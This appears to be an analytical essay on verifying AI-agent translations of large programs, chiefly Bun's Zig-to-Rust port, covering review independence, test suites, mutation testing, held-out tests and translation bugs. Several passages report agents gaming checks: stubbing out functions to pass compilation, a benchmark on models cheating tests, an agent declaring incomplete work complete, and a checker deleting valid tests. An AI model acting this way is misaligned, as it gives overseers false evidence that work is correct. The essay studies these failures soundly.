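Reviewers can't spot other mistakes without the original. Port C, which charges the higher shipping price from 12 kg, looks sensible on its own, and so does a block size of 64 in Bun's module resolver. During the translation, Bun's reviewers had the Zig file to compare against.

What happens to known bugs also depends on which document the reviewer has. A reviewer who compares the ports with the original approves port A, including its wrong price at 20 kg, and rejects port B. A reviewer who looks for faults using the price list does the opposite. Both reviewers are doing their job, but a fixer that obeys them in turn could change the line back and forth. The instructions must therefore include the team's rule for known bugs and the list of exceptions.

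A process like this also produces false alarms. michaellady found that in several phases two agents voted on each finding and a third broke ties. The third was told to answer "not confirmed" unless it had checked the Zig. michaellady thinks these defaults made the process lean towards finding bugs. At least one default seems to lean the other way, since verifiers had to treat a reported difference as refuted unless they could cite the line in each language and an observable effect. That rule keeps agents from "fixing" correct code, but it also discards real bugs whose effect nobody can work out by reading the code.

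Sumner gives three examples of the many bugs that review caught. He doesn't say how many it caught in total, so the 19 known regressions that it missed aren't enough to calculate a detection rate.

### Meeting the letter of an instruction

When Sumner told the agents to get every crate to compile, some of them replaced the functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but do none of the work. For example, a stub for a function that calculates shipping costs might return 0 euros for every parcel. Replacing functions with stubs reduces the number of compiler errors just as fast as fixing them.

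Agents had also begun to write long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, rather than repairing the stubs by hand. He reports that the agents stopped writing both stubs and long comments within a few hours. The rule only targets long justifications, though, so an agent can satisfy it with a stub and a short comment. The resolver's placeholder block size of 64, which also had a comment, reached users.

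Agents did better with placeholders that stop the program. When a function depended on something that did not exist yet, agents could insert Rust's `todo!`, which compiles but halts the program when reached, and add a note of what was missing. michaellady searched the merged code for these and found none left. The number 64 let the program keep running and looked like any other setting, so agents had much less reason to come back to it.

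Agents can also game the tests once passing them becomes the goal. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this with coding tasks altered so that a model can pass only by cheating. Frontier models cheated often, and stronger ones generally cheated more. The benchmark covers models from 2025, so it doesn't measure how often the models that write ports now cheat, but its results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

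Known bugs can create the same situation by accident. Suppose the shop's test suite includes the recorded price of 9 euros at 20 kg, and an agent's instructions are to follow the price list and make every test pass. The recorded price contradicts the list, so no program can legitimately do both. The agent might add a special case for the test or edit the expected value. Under strict equivalence there is no conflict, because the port must reproduce the bug. A team that wants the bug fixed should correct the test before the agents start.

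It also helps to prevent agents from changing the tests they are trying to pass. michaellady points out that Bun's team was still changing tests in the last two days before the merge, including the depth of the TOML test. However, one of those commits reversed earlier edits that had done more than add tests. Sumner reports that the port skipped or deleted no existing tests, and he checked by hand that they were running. Counting tests would not reveal a weakened assertion, a problem that also came up in Anthropic's port of its Messages API, the service through which other programs use its models.

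### Whether reviewers make independent mistakes

Both reviewers of each Bun file were Claude, like the agent that wrote it. A second reviewer is useful to the extent that it notices what the first one missed. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of bugs. If their misses are independent, two reviewers together miss 4%. But suppose that half of those misses are bugs that no instance of the model ever recognises, making up 10% of all bugs, and that each reviewer misses one in nine of the rest at random. Each still misses 20%, but adding reviewers soon stops helping:

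| Reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.01% |

The classic evidence that programmers share blind spots comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had proposed making critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority result. The calculations supporting this idea relied on the versions failing independently. To test that assumption, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on a million random inputs,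 and the experimenters compared its 241 results for each input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. When asked which parts had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

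Critics objected that a stricter development process would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a later NASA-led study with a process closer to the critics' own had reached the same conclusion. They added that programs can fail on the same input even when their mistakes are different, because the difficulty lies in what the programs must compute for that input. By their figures, voting among three versions still cut the failure rate from 0.07% of inputs, the average for a single version, to 0.004%. If the versions had failed independently, the rate with voting would have been below 0.00015%, about 27 times lower.

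Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems and 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they tested the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle.

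Programs written in different languages or by different agent systems still failed on some of the same inputs. In some cross-language pairs, both programs failed at least once, and more than half of these pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Taking the majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, largely by outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, the same as the number of shared failures within each language.

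Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. About 66% of pairs of programs for the same problem failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the proportion was about 72%. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. These results are discouraging for Bun's arrangement, where the same model writes and reviews the code under different instructions. However, asking a model to write code in an unusual way changes its task much less than asking it to look for faults in someone else's code.

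Outside programming, models also tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Using a reviewer model from another company therefore only partly solves the problem of shared errors, and it's unclear whether this will work better as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more in their errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways when they write code.

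None of these studies measured how often a model overlooks a fault in code that another instance of it wrote. Review also differs from voting because reviewers give reasons that others can check. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model, because a vote doesn't show which minority is right. In a review, one agent that explains when libuv frees a pipe can prevail over any number that approved the code. Shared errors therefore matter less for review than for voting, and cause harm mainly where every reviewer misses the same bug.

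An audit late in the Bun port found bugs in methods that take exclusive access to an object. Rust's compiler assumes that nothing else will change the object during that access, but Bun's methods often run a user's JavaScript, which can call back into Bun and change it. The compiled code may then keep using an old value. In one place, a loop that should have waited for a condition checked it once and then ran forever.

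After somebody found one such bug, agents searched the code for the pattern. They found 277 candidates and kept 73 after a vote. They then examined the machine code and found that 23 of these used an old value, while 46 broke the promise without doing harm in that build. They could not settle the other four. If two reviewers read every line, as Sumner reports, they missed all of these. The audit agents were also Claude, but they had a specific pattern to look for and could check candidates against the compiler's output. This seems to have helped more than another general reading would have.

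Review of the repairs was less reliable. Two days after the merge, michaellady found that one of the 23 places was still missing its fix, although three closely related methods had theirs. The team also dropped three faulty fixes that had been applied automatically in a later round of security work, including one that had introduced a use-after-free bug.

A team can measure its reviewers by planting faults in correctly translated files and counting how many the reviewers report. It should include faults that depend on differences between the two languages, because random typos alone would make the reviewers look better than they are.

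### What people read

Liu objects in *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite* that no human has read all of the new code. Two bots had approved the change, and the only person listed as a reviewer had not yet looked at it. The port's size supports Liu's objection. Reading the 1,009,272 added lines at an optimistic 1,000 lines an hour would take about 1,009 hours, more than the 264 hours in the eleven days the port took.

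Sumner read the guide and the lifetimes table, watched the workflows' output, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. He also read what he calls "a lot of the code" next to the Zig, but does not claim to have read all of it. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* attributes 88 of 6,755 commits to him because they carry his own computer's time zone. This is weak evidence of authorship, since he could have been running agents on that computer too, but it fits his account that he supervised the process and left the code to the agents.

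Liu argues that agents translate one function at a time and can miss constraints that span many functions and exist only in the original author's head. Liu worries that months later, an engineer may have to diagnose a strange crash in a program that nobody has ever understood.

Sumner replies that the port kept the old structure, so anyone who understands the Zig understands the Rust. He prints both versions of the function that decides whether two declarations of the same name may coexist, and they match almost line for line, including the comments. This answers much of Liu's objection, because engineers who knew the old code can find the same logic in the new code, and the person supervising the agents was the original author, who knew many of those constraints. Gergely lists such an engineer among the conditions for repeating the process elsewhere. Sumner's answer is therefore not available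 to a team porting a program whose authors have left.

Reviewers who read the original and the port side by side are good at finding a missing branch, a stub or a changed number. They are much worse at finding lines that look the same but behave differently, like the one that closed the pipe, because a reader who recognises every line is likely to move on. Sumner says most of the 19 regressions were of this kind. To find them, a team needs to list the ways the two languages differ and search the whole program for each one.

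The comparison also gets harder with time, because Bun's team plans to gradually rewrite the Rust in a more natural style. Just before the merge, the team removed the guide, the lifetimes table and the audit reports from the main code and combined the thousands of commits into one. michaellady could still recover them from the port's branch, but recommends keeping such records where maintainers will see them, with finished items crossed out. michaellady also thinks that one person checking the audit's 23-entry list before the merge would probably have found the missing fix.

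## What a passing test suite shows

Agents had reviewed every file of Bun's Rust version before the build servers first ran the full test suite on it, and 972 test files still failed. Running a program exposes mistakes that reviewers miss because the code looks right. The original's test suite is also the easiest strong evidence to get, because people wrote it before the port began, often adding a test when a user reported a bug. The agents can't influence the expected answers as long as they can't edit the tests.

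Bun's suite suited a port unusually well because it was in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. If a suite is in the old language, agents may have to translate the tests along with the program, and an agent that misunderstands a function can put the same misunderstanding into its test. Sumner gives these totals for three of the platforms, where an assertion is a single check, such as "this call returned 5":

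| Platform | Assertions | Tests | Test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 | 1,386,826 | 60,624 | 4,174 |
| macOS 14 | 1,259,953 | 58,850 | 4,175 |
| Windows 2019 | 1,007,544 | 57,337 | 4,173 |

A port that had mistranslated any widely used feature would have failed many of these tests. The port's record in use is consistent with its passing them. It has 19 known regressions, about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, and Sumner reports that barely anyone noticed when Claude Code switched to the Rust version.

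*A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* describes another port that relies on tests in the same way. The runtime is the code that supports OCaml programs as they run. The port passes the original project's unmodified test suite. The OCaml compiler can also build itself on the new runtime, which is a useful extra check because the compiler is a large, realistic program that wasn't written as a test.

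Agents also use test failures to decide what to fix next. *An x86-64 backend for raven-uxn* (Keeter, 2026) describes an agent translating part of an emulator from one processor's assembly language to another's. The first version did not compile. Once it compiled, it failed the unit tests, and once it passed those, it failed under fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of machine-generated inputs. Keeter credits the eventual success to having all of these checks. A port can therefore pass its unit tests and still contain bugs that another automatic check finds quickly.

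### The changes to Bun's tests

Jarred Sumner also gave figures in his reply to the Hacker News critic who accused the team of changing tests to make them pass. He said the merge changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines, mostly new tests, and removing 141. It did not skip or delete any existing tests or remove any of their assertions.

These are Sumner's own figures, but the changes are public and few enough to check. The 28 files are less than 1% of the suite. An edited line counts as one removal and one addition, so the merge altered or removed at most 141 old lines. One person could read those in an hour, but not the million lines of new Rust.

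Line counts can't show whether an edit weakened a test, though. Raising the depth of the nested TOML file changes very little text but substantially changes what the test requires. A commenter in the same discussion, who had noticed some tests becoming stricter, wished the team had proposed the test changes separately before the port. The team could then have run the edited tests on the Zig version. The new TOML test should have passed there too, because a file too deep for the Zig parser at 25,000 levels is also too deep at 200,000. A test edited to accept a mistake in the port would often have failed on the original.

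The accusation therefore looks unfounded as far as deleted and skipped tests go. How much the remaining tests would notice is a separate question.

### Code coverage and mutation testing

A test suite's thoroughness is usually measured by code coverage, the share of the program that runs during the tests. Line coverage counts the lines that run, while branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so an `if` needs one test where the condition is true and one where it is false.

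The shop's original shipping function has only one decision:

```
function price(kg) {
  if (kg < 20) return 5;
  return 9;
}
```

The shop's two tests, at 3 kg and 25 kg, reach 100% line and branch coverage, but the function still overcharges for a parcel of exactly 20 kg. Port C, which compares with 12 instead of 20, also passes both tests with full coverage. Coverage shows that a line ran, but the line may still give a wrong result for untested weights.

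Stricter measures have the same limit. *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* mentions that SQLite, a widely used database library, has a test suite that reaches 100% on MC/DC, a measure that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. SQLite's developers say their test code is roughly 600 times the size of the library. The shipping function has a single condition, so its two tests also reach 100% on MC/DC.

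Mutation testing measures whether tests notice mistakes. A tool makes one small change to the program, producing a "mutant", and runs the suite. If a test fails, the suite has caught the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants caught, leaving out those that behave exactly like the unchanged program. Here are five mutants of the shipping function:

| Mutant | Wrong or changed price at | Tests at 3 and 25 kg | With tests at 19 and 20 kg added |
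|---|---|---|---|
| `kg > 20` | every weight except 20 kg | caught | caught |
| returns 0 instead of 5 | under 20 kg | caught | caught |
| returns 0 instead of 9 | 20 kg and over | caught | caught |
| `kg < 12` | 12 to 19 kg | missed | caught |
| `kg <= 20` | 20 kg | missed | caught |

The two original tests have a mutation score of 60%, which describes them much better than their 100% coverage does. Adding a test that expects 5 euros at 19 kg catches the mutant identical to port C.

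The last mutant is identical to port B, which is the correct program. To catch it, the team has to add a test at 20 kg that expects 9 euros, the wrong price. Mutation testing uses the unchanged program as its standard, so a perfect score around a known bug means the tests pass only if the bug is present. A test that expects the correct price, 5 euros, would fail on the unchanged program, and mutation tools normally need a suite that passes on it. A team should therefore leave inputs that trigger known bugs out of the score, or fix the bugs first.

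For a port, the mutants should resemble translation mistakes, like the faults a team might plant to test its reviewers. A team doesn't need to try thousands. If a suite catches 270 out of 300 randomly chosen mutants, its true detection rate for mutants of that kind is probably within about three and a half percentage points of 90%. Sumner gives neither a coverage figure nor a mutation score for Bun's suite.

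### Why tests miss known bugs

Developers normally keep their test suite passing, so the original program passes it when the port begins. If the original gives a wrong result for some input, every active test that uses that input must therefore accept the wrong result. This is a selection effect, because the bugs left in a program are the ones developers did not have to fix to keep the suite passing.

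A known bug can be in one of four situations. There may be no test for it. There may be a test that the team skips, or one that runs but that the team has marked as expected to fail. Or a test may record the wrong answer as the expected one. For the parcel of 20 kg, the results are as follows:

| Test at 20 kg | Port A (charges 9) | Port B (charges 5) |
|---|---|---|
| none | suite passes | suite passes |
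| expects 5, skipped | suite passes | suite passes |
| expects 5, marked as expected to fail | suite passes | test runner reports an unexpected pass |
| expects 9 | suite passes | suite fails |

Port A passes every time, although it overcharges. Port B is correct, but the test suite either doesn't show this or reports a problem, except in the third row, where it gives a useful notice.

The suite is also poor at catching new mistakes near a known bug. Suppose a fourth port charged 50 euros at 20 kg. It would pass in the first three rows. In the third, the test checks for 5 euros, the port returns 50, and the test fails as the team predicted. An expected-failure test should therefore also record how the original fails, so that the team notices if the port fails differently.

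Intermittent bugs are an exception to the argument, because a test can require the right answer and still pass on most runs. Teams often rerun such tests until they pass. If a test fails on one run in twenty in the original, an occasional failure in the port is very weak evidence of changed behaviour unless somebody has measured both failure rates.

### How much a million assertions prove

If the port correctly handled every one of n inputs drawn independently and at random from real use, its failure rate would be below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For the 1,386,826 assertions on Debian, that bound would be roughly two failures per million.

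The assertions are not independent, however. A Bun test file contains 332 assertions on average, and assertions in the same file often share setup and run the same code. A loop that checks a thousand encoded characters makes a thousand assertions about one encoder. If the encoder is right for the first hundred, it will probably be right for the rest.

Statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups. If each group has m members and the correlation between members of a group is ρ, then n observations are worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for Bun's tests, but even a modest value makes a large difference:

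| Correlation within a file | Equivalent independent checks | Failure rate below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,386,826 | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | about 40,600 | 0.007% |
| 0.5 | about 8,300 | 0.036% |
| 1 | 4,174 | 0.07% |

Bun's assertions also appear to be very unevenly spread, with a small part of the test suite accounting for a large part of the total. The Windows run had 5% fewer tests than the Debian run but 27% fewer assertions. Either the missing tests contained far more assertions than average, or some tests make many fewer checks on Windows.

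Even the bottom row of the table is too favourable, for two reasons. First, developers choose tests to cover features and old bugs, so the tests are not a random sample of what users do. Second, the agents kept repairing the port until every test passed. Suppose a translation starts with 1,000 mistakes. Repairs leave 10 if the suite can detect 99% of them and 200 if it can detect 80%, but the final score is 100% in both cases. After such repairs, the mistakes that remain are the ones the suite could not detect, like the known bugs in the original.

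### Held-out tests and Reboot

To estimate what differences in behaviour remain, a team needs held-out tests, which the agents never saw. The best evidence of this kind comes from *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026). Their system, Reboot, translated six interpreters from C to Rust with no unsafe blocks.

Reboot first removes features from the C program, a few at a time, until almost nothing is left. The smallest version of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, could only print fixed text. Agents translate the smallest version and then restore the features one level at a time, and they must pass each level's tests before continuing. The six ports each took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780, and needed a person to intervene 1 to 11 times.

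One researcher spent 10 to 20 hours per program writing the held-out tests. The researcher studied the interpreter's features, wrote about ten test programs by hand, and used a coding agent to produce more. Running them on the C original confirmed the expected outputs. The researchers wrote these tests before looking at any translation and ran them only after the port was finished.

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Line coverage of provided tests | Provided test files passed | Held-out tests passed |
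|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 | 88% | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 (92%) |
| awk | 6,332 | 74% | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 (79%) |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 85% | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 (79%) |
| mujs | 17,090 | 88% | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (75%) |
| picoc | 8,486 | 81% | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 (70%) |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 81% | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 (62%) |

All six ports passed every test their agents could see, but together they failed 276 of the 1,096 held-out tests. The researchers had checked the expected outputs of the held-out tests against the C originals, so each failure is a difference from the original's behaviour. Most are presumably regressions, though a port that corrected a bug in the C program would also fail any test whose expected output included that bug.

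Wang and colleagues do not sort the failures by cause, but judging by their logs, some seem to come from missing features. While porting pocketpy, which runs a subset of Python, an agent declared its work on tuples (fixed lists of values) complete and listed tuple unpacking as a "known limitation". The supervisor sent the work back. An undeclared omission in a feature that no provided test used would have survived. The supervisor also agreed to a few differences, such as having picoc refuse two operating-system calls that the agents could not make without unsafe code.

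Line coverage did not predict the results. The provided tests for wren and mujs both covered 88% of the C code, yet wren's port failed 8% of its held-out tests and mujs's failed 25%. The awk suite had the lowest coverage and the second-best result. Lines of code per test file match the results somewhat better, at about 10 for wren, 91 for mujs and 280 for pocketpy. Bun has about 128 lines of Zig per test file. Six programs are too few to establish a rule, and test files vary greatly in size, so this is at most a reason to look beyond coverage.

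A second experiment shows more directly that ports with the same perfect score can behave very differently. Wang and colleagues translated mujs again with the same model and much the same instructions, but all at once instead of feature by feature. Both ports passed all 187 provided test files. The researchers then ran both ports on the 9,853 official JavaScript conformance tests that the C version of mujs passes. After small repairs to the code that runs the tests, the feature-by-feature port passed 84% and the all-at-once port passed 36%.

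The conformance suite contains about 11,725 tests, so the C version fails nearly 1,900. Wang and colleagues leave these out of the score, which is reasonable for measuring whether the port kept what worked. But those tests would show what happened to the original's known faults. A team with a public conformance suite should run both programs on all of it and report results separately for the tests the original passes and the tests it fails.

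The percentages don't apply to Bun. Wang and colleagues translated each program once per method, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model than the one Sumner used. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes, and Bun's suite is much larger. Still, the Bun port has no held-out result, because Sumner told the agents to make the entire suite pass. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) also reports that model-written translations often contain subtle bugs that unit tests and fuzzing can miss. Anthropic's Messages API port had a similar gap between passing its tests and matching real traffic.

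A team with a large suite could get a held-out result with little extra work by hiding a random tenth of its tests before the port begins, which for Bun would have been about 6,000 tests. The team should run the hidden tests once and record the pass rate before giving the failures to the agents, because a test is no longer held-out once someone uses it to guide a repair. If the project is open source, the model may already have seen the tests in training, so newly written ones are safer. Because the original passes the hidden tests from the old suite, the team can use them to estimate how many regressions remain but not how many known bugs the port fixed.

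### Twenty known security holes

Wang and colleagues tested known bugs separately. Public records list 30 security holes in the history of mujs. The researchers put 20 of them back into the current C version, had Reboot translate it, and ran the published attack input for each hole on both the C version and the translation. They also read the relevant code.

They classed 14 of the holes as eliminated. In one, the C program wrote up to 40 bytes of text into a 32-byte buffer when converting a number, while the Rust version requests as much memory as the text needs. They classed another four as "mitigated", meaning that the port no longer corrupts memory but fails in some other way, such as by running out of stack. The other two remained, and both let an attacker crash the program with deeply nested input. As outcomes for bug reports, that is roughly 14 fixed, 4 changed and 2 preserved.

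The translation of this version passed all 187 provided test files, as the translation of ordinary mujs had. Before it starts, Reboot checks that the C program passes its tests, so the C version presumably passed them with all 20 security holes present. If so, passing these tests can't show whether a port has closed the holes.

Running the attack inputs was much more informative, but it would have given a wrong count without the manual review. For one of the two remaining holes, the attack input ran without trouble in normal builds of the port and exposed the hole only in a build with a memory-error detector, which left less stack space. In another case, the port still generates the same faulty instructions as the C program, but they no longer do damage because Rust discards a list at the end of each function call. Wang and colleagues count this hole as eliminated, but the port has inherited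 the defect, and a later change could make it harmful again.

A third vulnerability disappeared because the agent added a recursion limit that the C code lacked. Wang and colleagues warn that the model may have remembered public fixes from its training. Some of the 14 may therefore have disappeared more because the bugs were well known than because the port was in Rust, and a team porting a private program with obscure bugs can expect fewer such fixes.

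### PostgreSQL's regression suite

A port can also pass every test in a well-known suite that leaves important behaviour unchecked. In 2026 Michael Malis used agents to produce pgrust, a Rust version of the database PostgreSQL. *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* describes two attempts. In the first, agents wrote a database from scratch. It passed about a third of PostgreSQL's regression tests after two weeks and 96% by early May, but Malis abandoned it in June. In the second, a conventional translation tool converted the C code to Rust, and then agents rewrote it piece by piece. After 13 days this version had 2.4 million lines, and it passed all 46,066 queries in the core regression suite.

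The score appears to be genuine. The post's writer had Claude compare 18 of the test files with PostgreSQL's own copies, and they matched byte for byte. All 230 entries in the list of tests to run were also present. The limits come from how the tests run:

- PostgreSQL's own test runner executes groups of tests in around twenty simultaneous sessions, while pgrust's public runner executes them one at a time. A mistake that appears only when two users change the same data would not show up.
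- The runner turns off fsync, the operating-system call that forces data onto the disk. This is normal for regression tests because it saves time, but such a run can't show whether data survives a power cut.
- PostgreSQL has a separate suite for isolation, which means keeping simultaneous transactions from interfering with one another. Malis reported that pgrust passed it, but the standard test command does not run it.
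- The public project had no automatic test runs, so a pass on one day does not show that later versions pass.

People choose a database largely for how it behaves with many users and after a crash, so these gaps are serious. According to its own documentation, pgrust is not ready for production.

PostgreSQL's history shows the selection effect in the same areas. In 2018 its developers discovered that they had misunderstood for twenty years how Linux reports fsync errors. In 2020 the testing group Jepsen found that version 12.3 could violate its strictest isolation guarantee, which requires simultaneous transactions to give the same results as if they had run one at a time. The developers fixed this bug within weeks. A faithful port made before either discovery would have reproduced the fault and could still have passed the regression suite.

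### When the expected answer is wrong

Tests can be wrong as well as incomplete. During the port of pocketpy, an agent that was not allowed to change tests reported that a test file seemed to use the wrong variable name. The supervisor told a separate checking agent to compare the line with the C version's test and, if the error was real, to correct the Rust copy and explain the change in a comment. In the port of mujs, by contrast, a checking agent removed 21 tests because it had decided that they needed features the program did not yet support. The C program did support them, and the supervisor had the tests put back.

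These cases are a good reason not to let the agent that writes the code decide whether a test is faulty, since it could avoid any difficult test by declaring the test wrong. But treating every test as correct would have forced the pocketpy agent to reproduce a typing mistake.

Errors in a test suite matter more when the suite serves as formal evidence. ESA's *LibmCS* (2022) describes a mathematics library for critical space systems. Its qualification kit includes a test suite that each project uses to qualify the library on its own hardware. Suppose a test in a suite like this expected the square root of negative zero to be positive zero. The common standard for computer arithmetic requires negative zero, so a correct port would fail. An agent told to make every test pass would break the correct code, and the project would have a passing result as evidence that the broken code works.

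Because a suite usually passes on the original, a wrong expected value often means the original makes the same mistake. It can also mean the test compares too loosely or never reaches the faulty line. For each disputed test, a team should find out where the expected value came from and run the test on the original before deciding what to correct.

### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, criticised Bun's evidence the day after Sumner published his account. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) argues that the case for shipping a million lines of unreviewed code depends on the tests being good enough to catch everything. But Sumner's reason for leaving Zig was a long list of bugs that those tests had not caught. Kelley has an interest in the dispute, since Sumner's account connects Bun's bugs with a feature of Zig, and his post is openly hostile to Sumner,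 but his argument doesn't depend on that interest or hostility.

Sumner lists regressions that the tests missed and also relies on the agents' reviews, without claiming that the tests catch everything. The bugs in the Zig version had survived years of testing, so the suite was certain to look bad at detecting them. New translation mistakes had not been filtered in this way, and the suite detected enough of them to fail 972 files.

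The compiler also helps, because ordinary Rust rules out many of the memory faults that the tests had missed in the Zig version. The suite is then needed mainly to catch wrong results, which tests detect better than memory faults.

Kelley's objection still holds for the bugs that remained in the port when the suite passed. The tests had missed them, just as they had missed the original's bugs, and some were in unsafe code, where the compiler gives less protection. Sumner's figures can't show how many there were. A held-out result or a mutation score would have been a much better reply to Kelley than the number of assertions.

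Kelley also disputes Sumner's statement that the team was already fuzzing Bun around the clock before the port. Kelley says the team told him on calls that they were not fuzzing anything. He doesn't date the calls, so both statements could be true of different periods, and neither side has published records that would settle it. The dispute is more relevant to how well tested the original was than to the port.

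Since the merge, the team has added continuous fuzzing of every parser in Bun. By July it had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes for bugs that the test suite, with over a million assertions, had not exposed. However, most of the memory faults Sumner listed from the Zig version were in compression, networking and buffer code, which fuzzing the parsers does not reach.

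## New defects that porting introduces

A translated line can look right and still behave differently, because the same text can mean different things in two languages. The expression `-7 % 3` equals 2 in Python and -1 in Rust. An agent that copies `%` unchanged from Python to Rust therefore changes some results for negative numbers, and tests that use only positive numbers still pass.

Most of the known regressions in Bun's port are of this kind. Sumner has published the code behind four of them. One is the lowered limit on stored filenames, where an agent left a placeholder. In the other three, the Rust looks like a reasonable translation of the Zig.

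### An assertion with a side effect

An assertion is a check in a program for something that should always be true at that point. Debug builds, which developers use while working, stop when an assertion fails. Release builds, which users get, often omit these checks to run faster.

Bun's development server keeps a graph of a project's files so that it can update the page in the browser when somebody edits one of them. For projects that use React, a popular library for building web pages, it also has to add a helper file to the graph. The Zig code did this inside an assertion. In shortened form:

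```
// Zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(helper) == refresh_index);

// Rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(&helper)? == refresh_index);
```

`insertStale` adds the file and returns its position in the graph, and the assertion checks the position. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates the argument, which adds the file, before calling `assert`. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro that omits the whole expression from release builds, including the insertion.

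| Build | Adds the file? | Checks the position? |
|---|---|---|
| Zig, debug | yes | yes |
| Zig, release for macOS and Linux | yes | no |
| Rust, debug | yes | yes |
| Rust, release | no | no |

Live updates broke in some React projects with an error about a missing property, but only in release builds of the port. Debug builds worked. To expose the fault, a test had to run on a release build and make the server reload a file in an affected kind of React project. The test suite passed, so evidently no test did both.

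A text search would have found it. Clippy, Rust's standard linter, has an optional check that flags `debug_assert!` lines calling code that can change data.

Rust also has `assert!`, which runs in every build, but using it everywhere could have caused a different problem. In tuananh's thread *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged* on the forum Lobsters, a commenter says that some of Bun's Zig assertions were known to be false, and that the team had switched assertions off in its fastest release builds instead of correcting them. With `assert!`, any false assertion that a user reached would have stopped the program. A faithful translation needs two lines:

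```
let index = graph.insert_stale(&helper)?;
debug_assert!(index == refresh_index);
```

### An odd byte at the end of a text file

UTF-16 text consists of two-byte units, so Bun has to reinterpret a list of bytes as a list of units. A five-byte file holds two complete units and one byte left over, perhaps because a download stopped early.

```
// Zig: ignores the fifth byte
const units = reinterpretSlice(u16, bytes);

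// Rust: stops the program
let units: &[u16] = bytemuck::cast_slice(bytes);
```

Bun's own helper, `reinterpretSlice`, divided the length by two and rounded down. Its replacement in the port, `cast_slice`, comes from a Rust library and panics, which stops the program, if the bytes don't divide evenly into units. Calling `Blob.text()` on such a file used to return a string, but in the port it ended the whole process. The team fixed this by first shortening the list to `bytes.len() & !1` bytes, so 5 bytes become 4.

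The two function names describe the same job, so a reviewer would have to know what each function does with leftover bytes to notice the difference. The compiler can't catch it because the length is unknown until the program runs. Evidently, none of the more than a million assertions covered a UTF-16 file with an odd number of bytes.

A test with an odd-length input would have caught the mistake. Fuzzing could have caught it too, but the fuzzer would need example files to start from or feedback about which inputs reach new code. Purely random bytes would rarely reach the UTF-16 code, because Bun treats a file as UTF-16 only if it starts with a particular two-byte marker, and random data does so about once in 65,536 attempts.

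The original's behaviour was debatable. Text decoders in web browsers put a replacement character in place of an incomplete unit, which at least shows the reader that something is missing. By that standard, the Zig version had a small bug, which the port turned into a crash and the repair restored. Under strict equivalence, that was the right repair. A team that wants the replacement character can add it later as a separate change.

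### Colour markers replaced too late

Bun's messages contain short colour markers, such as `<r>` to return to normal text. Before showing a message, Bun replaces each marker with a control code that the terminal understands. It also replaces each `{}` placeholder with a value, such as a package name.

```
// Zig
Output.pretty("<r>{f}<r>", .{link});

// Rust
Output::pretty(format_args!("<r>{}<r>", link));
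```

In Zig, the message template was a compile-time parameter, so Bun replaced the markers during compilation, before there was any value to insert. Rust functions have no such parameters, so the port's function received the finished message and searched all of it for markers, including the inserted value.

The command `bun update -i` shows a menu of packages to update, with each name as a clickable link. The control code that closes a link ends in a backslash. For a package called oxfmt, the two versions worked as follows:

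| Step | Zig | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | replaces both `<r>` markers | inserts the link, so its last backslash comes just before the final `<r>` |
| 2 | inserts the link | replaces the markers, but takes the backslash as part of the final one |
| On screen | oxfmt | oxfmtr |

The final marker lost its meaning and its `r` appeared as a letter. The team replaced the function with a macro, which can process the template during compilation, as Zig did.

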